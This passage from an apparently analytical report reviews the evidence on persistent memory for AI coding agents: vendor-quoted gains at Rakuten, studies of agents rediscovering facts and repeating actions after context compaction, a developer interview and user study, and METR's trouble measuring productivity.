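The other figures in the table come from customers whom Anthropic quotes in its marketing. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. But in an interview in Anthropic's *Inside Rakuten’s plan to turn every employee into a builder*, a Rakuten manager says that cost and latency both fell by more than 30%. Neither page gives the number of errors, defines them, or describes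 what else changed during the pilot. Memory could plausibly help an agent that repeats similar tasks avoid most of its earlier mistakes, but people also improve their prompts in the first weeks of a project, which could explain part of the drop in errors.

### How often agents and users repeat themselves

Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, looked at 107 coding sessions on one open-source project and found 68 facts that agents had rediscovered on different tasks. Agents learned one build requirement in 59 of the sessions. In one example, tests failed because a package was present but had not been compiled. The count doesn't include how long each rediscovery took, and if the fix takes two steps, the 59 rediscoveries wasted little time. Dolezal's company, Dosu, sells shared memory for agents, and its saved notes contained some errors, including wrong file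 paths and a claim that the cited source did not support.

*One Run Is Not Enough* counted repeated actions within a single task, using a small model, Gemma 4 31B, in a harness that compacts at only 14,336 tokens. Over 16 runs without memory, the agent exactly repeated a file read, a command or a question 83 times, and 53 of these repeats came after a compaction. Compaction may not have caused all 53, because agents have more to repeat later in a run. Automatically putting the agent's last finding back into the context after each compaction made no measurable difference to how many tasks it solved.

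For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Five described starting new sessions either with a handoff command or by explaining the project again. One said that handoff documents "dump everything in there", and another found the constant re-explaining tiring. Eleven rarely read their instruction files in full as the files grew, and could not tell which rules the agent had followed. This is a problem for proposals that rely on people reviewing what agents carry over, since people may not read the notes even when they are readable.

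In the same study, 132 people completed two software projects over several sessions. Those who could see, edit and limit the agent's memory did significantly better than those with automatic memory or a plain instruction file, and didn't report a higher workload. No group worked without memory, so the experiment compares ways of managing memory but doesn't show how much memory itself helped. No one appears to have measured how often users repeat an instruction with memory on and off.

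A field experiment on working time would be difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems METR, a research organisation, had measuring how AI tools in general affect developers' speed. An earlier METR experiment had found that the tools slowed experienced developers down by 20%. In a new one, started in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay probably changed who volunteered. Time measurements were also unreliable for people running several agents at once.

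Memory is easier to test in one respect, because a company can switch it off for a random share of users without taking away the agent. GitHub's tests show that this is practical. Time would still be hard to measure, so counts of merged changes, errors and repeated instructions are more promising measures.
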